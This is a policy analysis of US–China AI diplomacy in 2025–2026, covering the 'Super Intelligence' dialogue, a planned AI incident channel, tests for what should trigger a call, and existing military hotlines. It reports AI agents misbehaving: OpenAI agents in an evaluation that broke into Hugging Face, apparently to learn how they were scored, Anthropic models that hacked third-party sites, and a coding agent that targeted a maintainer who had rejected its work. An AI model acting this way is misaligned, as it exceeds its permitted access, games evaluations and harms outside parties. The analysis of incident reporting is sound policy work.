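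The Geneva talks did not resume after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, though neither government formally ended them. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, mainly to settle a truce in their trade war. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI among the fields where the two countries could cooperate, but the meeting led to no AI talks.

The gap between official rounds eventually reached 28 months. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that the two governments were planning an official dialogue on AI, and described it as a first. The Geneva round had taken place two years earlier, so "first" can only mean the first under the current administration or the first in the new format. Either way, it indicates that no further round had taken place by that date, including in the two months after the Beijing summit.

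### What Mythos changed

There was a change in Washington in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April. Elmgren and Koh take this as a sign that the administration wanted an incident channel for its own reasons.

The case for this is reasonable because hospitals, banks and power companies in both countries run much of the same software, so a model that can find unknown flaws in it threatens both. Mythos also made it easier to imagine criminals using a similar model, a danger that officials can discuss without accusing each other. In June the administration issued its order on voluntary early access to advanced models, so its interest in them was not only diplomatic.

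The summit would have taken place without Mythos, because Trump had accepted an invitation to Beijing months before April. Xi had also named AI as a subject for cooperation at Busan. At most, the model helped to move AI up the summit's agenda. Mythos is also a stronger reason to discuss dangerous capabilities than to set up an alert channel. In June, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government service, which is much closer to the kind of event that one government would need to report to another. How much weight officials gave to either case is not public.

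### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published two days later, reported that the two countries had agreed they should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase became the general heading for later agreements, including the one on AI.

At the summit, the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina published a collection of Chinese expert views under a headline about the two countries launching an AI dialogue, but they had only announced it, and no delegations met. Fudan University (2026), in an assessment dated 25 May, said that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. American specialists were less optimistic in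 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, where they discussed the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels for consultation.

The less optimistic view proved right, at least on speed, as the first talks came four months after the summit. Preparations for Xi's return visit to Washington then seem to have given officials a deadline. According to Asia Times, by September managing risks from frontier models and protecting intellectual property were near the top of the summit agenda.

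### New York, 20 September 2026

The talks finally took place within a trade negotiation. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on the weekend before the summit, during the eighth round of the two countries' economic consultations. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* carried the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement of 24 September, which named the two men as the leaders of this first dialogue. The English version in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) specifies more clearly that it was the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which is consistent with diplomats having already met in Geneva.

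The two governments described the talks between Bessent and He rather differently. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges during economic consultations. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line, to reach a common view of major risks such as AI agents that escape control. They would take this up again in Shenzhen in November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to be national security threats.

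That threshold would sensibly keep routine failures off the line, but it is an awkward trigger because each government decides for itself what threatens national security, and often decides late. An American company might also see a strange intrusion as an engineering fault for several days before anybody in Washington saw it as a security matter.

The New York talks left most of these details open. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* then set out what the November round might cover:

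- Shared categories and grades of AI risk, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- The scope and procedure for notifying incidents, including which events a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if it fails to report.
- A wider setting for AI governance, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

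The second item goes well beyond the voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh proposed. Yuyuan Tantian argued that the arrangement should not remain a verbal promise and that there should be consequences for not reporting. It reasoned that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which depends on notifications. This is commentary in a semi-official outlet, and Chinese negotiators may have wanted less. Still, it is the fullest public description from the Chinese side of what the channel would need, and it shows how much work remained after the presidents announced the channel.

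The same article quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could go first. California has many frontier developers, so it could plausibly help with shared definitions or company reporting, but it could not assure Beijing about the US military's intentions.

The choice of Bessent and He also moved AI from foreign policy and national security staff, who had led the Geneva talks, to economic officials. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, led the New York talks, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry expected follow-up work to stay within the trade mechanism. This arrangement helps because the trade teams meet often and Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could now delay work on incident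 alerts.

### The agreement of 25–26 September

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account late on 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reproduces the AI passages from the White House and the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council's wording matches the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

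| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "The two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject matter | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

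The two versions are so similar that officials must have worked from a common draft, but some of the small differences between them are informative.

The dialogue already exists in the American version, but in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. The American wording makes sense if Washington counted the New York talks as the first meeting. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. Both governments said they had agreed "to establish" the channel, so neither claimed that it already existed.

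"By November" allows an earlier meeting than "in November", though a mid-November meeting in Shenzhen would have satisfied both wordings. More importantly, the two governments set a date only for the dialogue. The channel has no deadline, so neither government can accuse the other of missing one.

The difference in names reflects Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". None of the eight Chinese items records such an agreement, and the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless as long as everybody treats the terms as equivalent. But researchers already used "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and a duty officer who read it that way might not report a stray drone or an ordinary model that had broken into a database. A one-line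 definition would remove this risk.

Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted on the day that it was also unclear what kind of notification each side would have to give the other.

The planned military memorandum appeared in a separate sentence after the eight items. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) accordingly described the governments as speeding up work on military crisis communications.

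### What each government wanted from it

Officials began to explain the agreement within days but stressed different things. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

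Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for that, and was willing to keep up exchanges with Washington through the dialogue and other channels, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and to prevent misuse together, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

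So Washington wanted to keep the dialogue from becoming global, while Beijing saw it as part of a wider international effort. The third item on Yuyuan Tantian's list, a larger role for other countries, is what Kratsios ruled out. This disagreement could easily take up a whole meeting, but it matters much less for the channel, since two governments can exchange warnings about a runaway model while disagreeing about the United Nations. That is a good reason for officials to negotiate the channel separately, or at least first.

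Guo also described the dialogue as integral to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". This gives the dialogue high-level political support but ties it to the state of the whole relationship. If relations broke down, Beijing would have a ready reason to suspend the dialogue, as it suspended military contacts in 2022.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reported that he described the alert channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish, but he did not say it was working.

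Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the trade balance and farm exports. An hour on those subjects, with interpreters, was too short for the presidents to settle which AI incidents a government should report and how quickly, so they could only have approved something that officials had already prepared.

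The official Chinese account of the meeting focused on the relationship as a whole. According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, and Xi said the key to keeping up momentum was concrete action to carry out what the presidents had already agreed. The channel would be an obvious candidate for such action.

Bessent reported a more definite result, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). This agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general.

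Bessent described the need for human involvement in three different ways, so it is hard to say how far it extends. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a ship's defensive system that fires at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot. The third might only require a general to order the campaign, after which machines could choose their own targets. Armed forces could accept the third version fairly easily but would have great trouble with the first.

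Both governments recorded the Lima commitment on human control in their own written accounts. The only evidence so far for the Shenzhen commitment is one American official's remarks in a television interview. The commitment may well be real, and a written version may follow. Until then, a commander on either side would be unwise to rely on it when judging whether the other side's machine had acted on orders.

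In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that Monday, three days before the presidents met. Reuters' account of the interview contains nothing about the incident channel.

### Did the November exchange happen, and is the channel working?

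Official statements show that the two governments held AI talks before the September agreement, on the weekend of 20 September, led by Bessent and He. The last known round before that was in Geneva. The summits in Busan and Beijing included AI, but delegations did not meet on it.

It is less certain whether the exchange that both governments promised for November took place. The presidents met that month and discussed AI among other subjects, and either government could say that this fulfilled the promise. But neither appears to have announced a session of the AI dialogue itself, with named delegations and an agenda like the one Yuyuan Tantian described.

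The Board of Trade is a useful comparison because the same summits produced it and the same economic officials oversee it. Ng reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the board had held its first meeting by video six days earlier and that a working group on agriculture would soon meet. Since the ministry announced the trade meeting within a week, its silence about an AI session suggests that there had been none by then, although officials might prefer to keep a first technical discussion of AI failures quiet.

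A Chinese opinion article published on 24 November is also weak evidence that the dialogue had not yet taken place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Its photo caption still describes the next dialogue as set for November. An editor may have copied the caption from the September announcement, but it would be odd for an article on this subject to omit a session held in Shenzhen the week before. The exchange therefore remains unconfirmed, though it could have taken place late in the month or in private.

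There is no public sign that the channel is operating. As of early December neither government had announced a start date, a host agency or a first test message, and Bessent's remarks of 10 November remain the latest official description of it. The two governments may have exchanged telephone numbers without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives officials another deadline like the one that seems to have helped in September.

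### Talks as a stopgap

Officials can still call each other without a crisis channel, and the talks have made it clearer whom they might call. If an American model had broken into a Chinese hospital network in October 2026, Bessent could have called He. The two men had negotiated for months and both could speak for their presidents, so a reassurance from either would be more credible than one from a duty officer.

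The arrangement would also have been slow and fragile. Mid-afternoon in Washington is the middle of the night in Beijing, and a vice-premier is not on call around the clock. Neither man could have explained what the model was doing. Bessent would have had to ask the company, which might still have been finding out, and He Lifeng would have had to contact whoever ran the hospital's network. Both are economic officials who command no troops, so if the intrusion had looked like the start of an attack, each would have had to pass the news to his country's armed forces in the minutes or hours when commanders were deciding how to respond.

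Scheduled meetings are slower still. The New York and Shenzhen talks were two months apart, even in an unusually busy year for US–China diplomacy. That delay is acceptable if one government discovers that criminals have stolen a model, or wants to explain an odd episode from the previous month. It would probably give a better account at the next session than it could immediately. But if another government might mistake a malfunction for an attack, a meeting two months later could only help the two sides understand what had gone wrong.

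The talks are also a weak substitute because they depend on particular people staying in office and on speaking terms. The American officials whom Yang Tao met in Geneva were gone within eight months, and after they left, no agreed office in Washington had to take a Chinese call about AI. Bessent and He could leave too. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the participants commit to contacting each other between meetings when something extraordinary happens. This would be an improvement if the governments attached the commitment to posts and named a deputy for each. It would need no new equipment and hardly any negotiation, and officials could do it in Miami while they argue about what counts as an incident.

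## Which events would justify a call

The threshold Bessent proposed in New York, AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, is the closest thing to a published trigger for the US–China channel. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that Bessent presented the idea as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The presidents do not seem to have refined the threshold in November. Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

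A workable trigger has to be more exact than "national security event", which would not help a duty officer much in deciding whether to call.

### The parts of a trigger

The two governments could agree that an officer must call within an hour of judging it more likely than not that an AI system is acting outside its operators' control, could interrupt an essential service such as electricity or hospital care, and has reached networks in the other country.

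This invented rule specifies the kind of event, its severity, whether it crosses a border, how sure the caller must be and how urgent the call is. Removing any of these would change what the officer does. If the rule did not mention AI, every serious power cut with foreign effects would qualify. If it did not require cross-border effects, each government would have to tell its rival about purely domestic accidents, and neither would keep doing so for long. Without a standard of certainty, cautious officers would wait for proof and nervous ones would call on the basis of a rumour.

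Certainty is the most complicated part, because an official can be sure that something has happened without knowing whether AI caused it, or know that AI caused it without knowing who was responsible. Establishing responsibility may take months. The published tests differ considerably in how much of this an official must know before calling.

Chinese sources have concentrated on what kind of event would justify a call. Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing the categories of the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunction can produce emergencies, but systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market, mostly build up over years and belong in a standing dialogue.

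Before the September talks, CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, also called in a post for genuine security threats to be distinguished from technological competition. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments define "genuine security threat", narrowly at first. But the think tank wanted the definition to identify threats that would justify slowing AI development. A call is a much smaller step, so governments should be willing to make one on weaker grounds.

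### What IAPS counts as an incident

IAPS researchers Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers human life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Because the event only has to endanger life or property, a government can call before anybody has been hurt.

The definition covers many kinds of event, since those four causes include nearly everything that can go wrong with an AI system. It requires a high level of severity and urgency, measured by the response an incident needs. Officials therefore do not have to count casualties, but they may learn what response an incident needed only after it has spread. The definition has no standard of certainty, and it does not require an incident to cross a border, though Elmgren and Koh list unintended cross-border effects among the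 risks the channel should cover.

They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. That seems right, since a duty officer can do nothing about a decline that has been going on for months. They also send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms. A hotline would probably not last if governments used it to accuse each other of attacks. The word "clearly" still leaves room for calls about an attack whose author is not yet known.

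Elmgren and Koh have not published the three tiers that would govern the channel's use. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions, so the tiers may run from routine exchanges through notification to urgent coordination, but this is a guess. Another group of researchers has published a framework with three levels and a procedure for choosing among them.

### An eight-step test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out to determine when an AI incident needs an international response. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An official would take these in order:

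1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how confident is the assessor of this?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military uses? The researchers propose no exclusions of their own but follow those in existing law.
3. Has a model helped somebody with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, has anyone stolen a model's weights, or has a developer lost control of a model? If so, the official escalates at once.
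4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

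The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate. An event usually reaches this outcome through a yes at step 3, or through severe harm at step 5 and a need for coordination at step 6. "Alert" means that other countries should have the information or may need help, for example after a revealing near miss. "Discard" means that no international response is necessary.

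Step 3 follows the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think an equally early trigger makes sense for AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. A good example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The developer may notice the theft but cannot see what the thief does with the copy.

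Step 4 comes before the assessment of harm because many small incidents can add up to a severe one. Step 1 is less suitably placed for a crisis channel, because officials who cannot tell whether AI was involved may stop there and never reach the emergency list.

### How ten real incidents fared

The researchers applied the steps to ten documented incidents. For each, they asked whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied facts such as the number of countries affected to see when the answer would change.

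The table gives their results. The last column applies Elmgren and Koh's definition to the same incidents, a comparison that neither group made.

| Incident | Result | Would it fit the IAPS definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked, state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | No, once investigators attributed it to a state |
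| Thousands of users made non-consensual sexualised images with Grok, including images of minors | Escalate | Probably not, as the harm was mainly to dignity and accumulated over many images |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | No, as it needed no large-scale response |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | No, as there was no single event |
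| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | No, as it was too small |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Probably not, as AI's part was unconfirmed and the danger had passed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | No, as this was deliberate use by a state |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | No, as the AI system did not cause the danger |
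| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated articles | Escalate | No, as investigators attributed them to a state |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | No, for the same reason |

None of the five escalated incidents fits the IAPS definition. Investigators attributed three to states, and the other two were harms that built up across many users. The two tests serve different purposes. Gomez and colleagues ask whether an incident requires countries to work together. After a Russian influence campaign, for example, most of that work would be among the targeted countries. For a US–China channel, the question is whether the other government in particular needs to hear about the event now.

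The exercise is better evidence of where such rules fail than of how accurate this one is, because the researchers designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the answers themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The image and chatbot cases show how much judgement was involved. Both led to escalation when the researchers assessed many small harms together, but neither reached Level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions.

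### Rules that miss events

The same research compares the framework with two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, describes three ways such rules miss events, and the longer paper adds a fourth.

The most dangerous fault in a crisis channel is a trigger that requires confirmed harm, because the call would come too late to prevent much. SB 53, for example, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have been running the model for weeks.

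Rules can also fail when they are applied to each event separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the abusive images an hour, and an assessor looking at one image would not have called it an international incident. A more likely example between governments is a series of brief intrusions by the same model, with some victims in each country. Neither government would see the whole pattern unless they shared information about incidents that seemed too minor to report.

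Some legal wording is hard to apply in a hurry. One of the AI Act's categories is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so an official would first have to work out which obligations those are and whether anyone has infringed them. "National security event" has the same weakness. Exact figures can be just as unhelpful if they are too high. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion, and Gomez and colleagues point out that a cyber breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below both. They prefer the approach in DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which uses several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. Thresholds like these would suit a duty officer quite well, but a day is too long to wait when a malfunction might look like an attack.

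Another problem is that some harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on some users, have no clear beginning or end. If these harms counted as a trigger, officials would have to escalate permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the usual rate of harm and escalating when it changes abnormally. Two governments could more easily leave such harms to their standing dialogue.

### Five hard cases

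The IAPS channel is voluntary, so its definition can permit a call or rule one out but never require one. In the eight-step framework, "escalate" comes closest to requiring a call, "alert" to permitting one and "discard" to ruling one out. Gomez and colleagues do not specify whom to call, so the table applies their test as if Washington and Beijing had adopted it for a bilateral channel.

| Case | IAPS definition | Eight-step framework |
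|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Permits a call only if the incident needed an urgent, large-scale response | Probably requires one |
| Stolen model weights | Permits one, unless the thief was clearly a state | Requires one |
| A military drone that misbehaves | Rules it out in most cases | Rules it out if military exclusions apply |
| A third country's runaway system | Permits one | Requires one if the developer has lost control |
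| A near miss with no harm | Rules out an urgent call but allows a routine exchange | Permits an alert if others share the weakness |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI had plainly lost control of them in the ordinary sense, which should be enough for escalation at step 3. This is not certain, because Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to the case of a coding agent that targeted a software maintainer, which they also classed as a loss of control. But an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is a much stronger case for escalation.

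Under the IAPS definition, Washington could reasonably have chosen not to call if the two companies' security teams could handle the break-in. It would have had far more reason to call if the victim had been a Chinese platform. Chinese investigators would then have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from an American company, and their first thought would not have been that the intruders wanted to find out how the platform scored a test.

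The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the break-in and let Chinese officials ask questions. The briefing could be valuable two months after the event, when investigators know much more. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its internal models had hacked third-party sites. If the two companies' incidents had a common cause, officials would assess them together under step 4, and a briefing could cover both.

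The two tests disagree most about stolen weights. Under the eight-step framework, theft alone justifies a call, whoever the thief is. Elmgren and Koh give a narrower example, in which non-state actors steal a frontier model and it spreads uncontrollably across global networks. It is less clear under their test whether one stolen copy that nobody has used yet "endangers" anyone.

Washington would also hesitate to tell Beijing that criminals were selling a copy of an American model, because Beijing would be a likely buyer. A duty to report every theft immediately might therefore be hard for either government to accept. They might more easily agree to report a theft once the thief has offered the model widely or used it in an attack, when there is less of a secret to protect.

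Most of the tests weigh against using an AI hotline for the stray drone, although Ruhl's argument for a hotline began with that case. An official using the eight-step framework would stop at step 2 if existing law excluded military systems. One lost drone would rarely need the large-scale response that the IAPS definition requires, and Godek and Elmgren would send any call over existing defence links.

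Sending the call elsewhere is reasonable if somebody answers there. But both tests leave out how likely the other government is to misread an event. A single drone may do no damage and still be worth an immediate call, because the PLA might think it was the start of an attack. For two nuclear-armed rivals, the risk of misreading probably belongs among the criteria. Including it would also have distinguished a break-in at a Chinese platform from one at Hugging Face.

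Ruhl's third-country system, which is making money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, fits the IAPS definition well. It is an urgent threat to property, and the definition doesn't require the system to be American or Chinese. The September channel may be narrower, since EconoTimes reported that Bessent spoke of incidents involving each side's own models.

The eight-step framework requires escalation if the developer has lost control, but in Ruhl's scenario China learns about the system from outside. The laboratory might insist that it was running an ambitious trading experiment. If Beijing could not show otherwise, it would have to rely on the harm done so far, which might be slight and would justify an alert at most. An alert would be inadequate when the two governments may have only minutes. A lower standard of certainty would help, because Beijing could then call if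 it reasonably suspected that the laboratory had lost control, and describe this as a suspicion. Somebody would also have to tell the third country's government, which is best placed to make the laboratory shut the system down.

Near misses are easier to handle. The Moltbook database is a typical case. Researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. They did little harm, but an attacker could have done a great deal, so Gomez and colleagues classed the incident as an alert. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. A database flaw that has already been fixed doesn't justify an urgent call to a foreign official, but it would suit the routine exchanges that Elmgren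 and Koh want between emergencies.

Near misses that the other side may have noticed are an exception and would justify a call. If an AI warning system falsely reported a missile launch and an officer caught the mistake after forces had gone on alert, the error would be over without having caused harm. But the other country's satellites might have seen the forces move, and its government would want an explanation that night.

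### Triggers set too low or too high

If the threshold for a call were low, duty officers would spend their time on trivial incidents. Ruhl notes that the AI Incident Database already has thousands of entries. If even a small share of these led to messages, officers would learn that messages were usually unimportant and might read a serious one too slowly. Every notification also reveals something about a company's weaknesses or a government's ability to detect them, so officials would soon look for reasons not to send minor ones and might then get used to withholding messages in general.

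A high threshold for calls keeps the line quiet until people have been hurt, by which time the other government may have formed its own view of what happened. Officers also get no practice, so if the first real message arrives after two years of silence, the person on duty may never have handled one and may have to look up what the form means.

Failing to call about a dangerous-looking event might contribute to a retaliatory attack, while a needless call might make a few people lose a night's sleep and cause some embarrassment. This is a reason to require little certainty from the caller but set a high standard for the event's potential severity. An officer would call about a possible loss of control at a power grid, even on thin evidence, but would leave a confirmed theft of email addresses for the next meeting.

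The governments could also combine the two approaches, with a short list of events that each must report and a wider class that either may report. A list like the one at step 3 would be a reasonable start, with the reservation about stolen weights and the addition of malfunctions that the other side might mistake for an attack. Required calls also have the advantage of revealing little about how alarmed the caller is, whereas a government that chose to call might worry about looking weak or guilty. For events not on the mandatory list, officials could use their judgement and send minor cases in a monthly summary, which would give the duty officers some practice.

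### When nobody knows the cause

The exclusion of state attacks works well once an investigation is finished, but during an incident officials may not know whether they are dealing with a fault, a criminal or a foreign government. Suppose that in the Claude espionage campaign, Anthropic had at first known only that somebody was using its model against infrastructure in several countries. Under the IAPS definition, Washington could have warned Beijing if the danger was serious enough. Once investigators linked the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, the definition would have ruled out the warning, even though the danger to the victims would have been the same.

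If American officers had already opened the incident on the channel, they would then have had to move it elsewhere. Their Chinese counterparts, knowing the rule, could infer that Washington now blamed a state, quite possibly China. The move would amount to an accusation, perhaps before anyone in Washington had decided to make one. To avoid this, officials might delay reaching a conclusion or keep uncertain cases off the channel.

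The eight-step framework does not exclude attacks by states, so officials need not know who was responsible, but they must decide at the start whether AI was a cause. Gomez and colleagues discarded the alleged ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That is sensible for a plot the police have already broken up, but it would be a bad result for a spreading failure in a power grid, where engineers might need days to tell whether the cause was an AI agent or ordinary malicious software.

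Governments also cannot count on learning quickly who was responsible. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors identified the pattern in the Russian influence campaigns. The AI developers' own data would not have revealed it, even if the companies had pooled all of it.

A better rule would depend on what the caller can observe at the time. The notification form could include "cause unknown" as an ordinary answer to what role AI played and who was responsible, much as the 1971 US–Soviet agreement covered "unexplained" incidents. Once duty officers had opened an incident, it would stay open until both sides agreed that the danger was over, even if evidence later pointed to a state. Diplomats could deliver any accusation through an embassy while the duty officers kept exchanging information about which systems were failing and how to stop the damage from spreading.

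## A separate AI line or an addition to military and cyber links

American and Chinese officials already have several ways to reach each other in a crisis, none designed with AI in mind. The two governments could extend these channels to AI incidents, build a new line, or divide AI incidents between the existing channels and a new one.

### The links that already exist

| Link | Who uses it | How contact begins |
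|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline (1998) | The two presidents | One president's staff asks for a call on a secure line |
| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | Defence ministers, senior officers and officials they name | A written request that names both speakers and gives a reason |
| MMCA (1998) | Naval and air officers, with defence officials | Scheduled meetings |
| Cybercrime hotline (agreed in 2015) | Law enforcement and cyber security officials | One side complains that the other has not dealt with a request for help |

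Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to create the leaders' hotline at their Washington summit in October 1997, and their governments set it up the following spring. The presidents used it in May 1998 to discuss India's nuclear tests. A president can give the most credible reassurance but is the wrong person to explain why an AI model has entered a hospital network.

The two defence establishments did not get their own line for another ten years. The United States first suggested one in 2003, according to SpaceWar's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*. The talks gained momentum when President George W. Bush raised the subject with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Officials signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, and defence secretary Robert Gates made the first call in April, less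 than six weeks later. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) describes a brief call in which Gates congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister.

Chinese officials said the China-US military hotline would give defence and military leaders instant contact on major issues of common concern, especially in emergencies, according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008). That description is broad enough to cover an emergency involving a military AI system.

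The MMCA provides meetings rather than a line. Defence ministers William Cohen and Chi Haotian signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Either side can end it with three months' notice (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998), but neither has in nearly 29 years. Unlike the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, the MMCA did not set rules for captains and pilots. The two militaries added such rules only in 2014.

Meetings under the MMCA have been interrupted and later resumed. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in April 2001, officers met under the agreement that September to discuss how to avoid another collision. PLA officers failed to appear for a session in December 2020. Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024. The agreement remained in place whenever the two sides wanted to meet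 again, which supports Godek and Elmgren's choice of it as a model for a standing dialogue. But it is a poor guide to how a crisis line would perform, because the meetings stopped when relations were at their worst.

### What the 48-hour rule means

Elmgren and Koh write that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. This rule does not apply in a crisis. If it did, the link would be nearly useless for explaining a stray machine.

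The procedure is in an annex on military crisis notification, which the two defence ministries added in 2015 to a 2014 memorandum. For an ordinary call, the side proposing it should give 48 hours' notice, and the two sides should then agree on the speakers and the time. The annex continues: "During a crisis, a call may be requested without advance notice." Both sides should also try to complete a call within 48 hours of the first proposal, and this second 48-hour figure may have added to the confusion.

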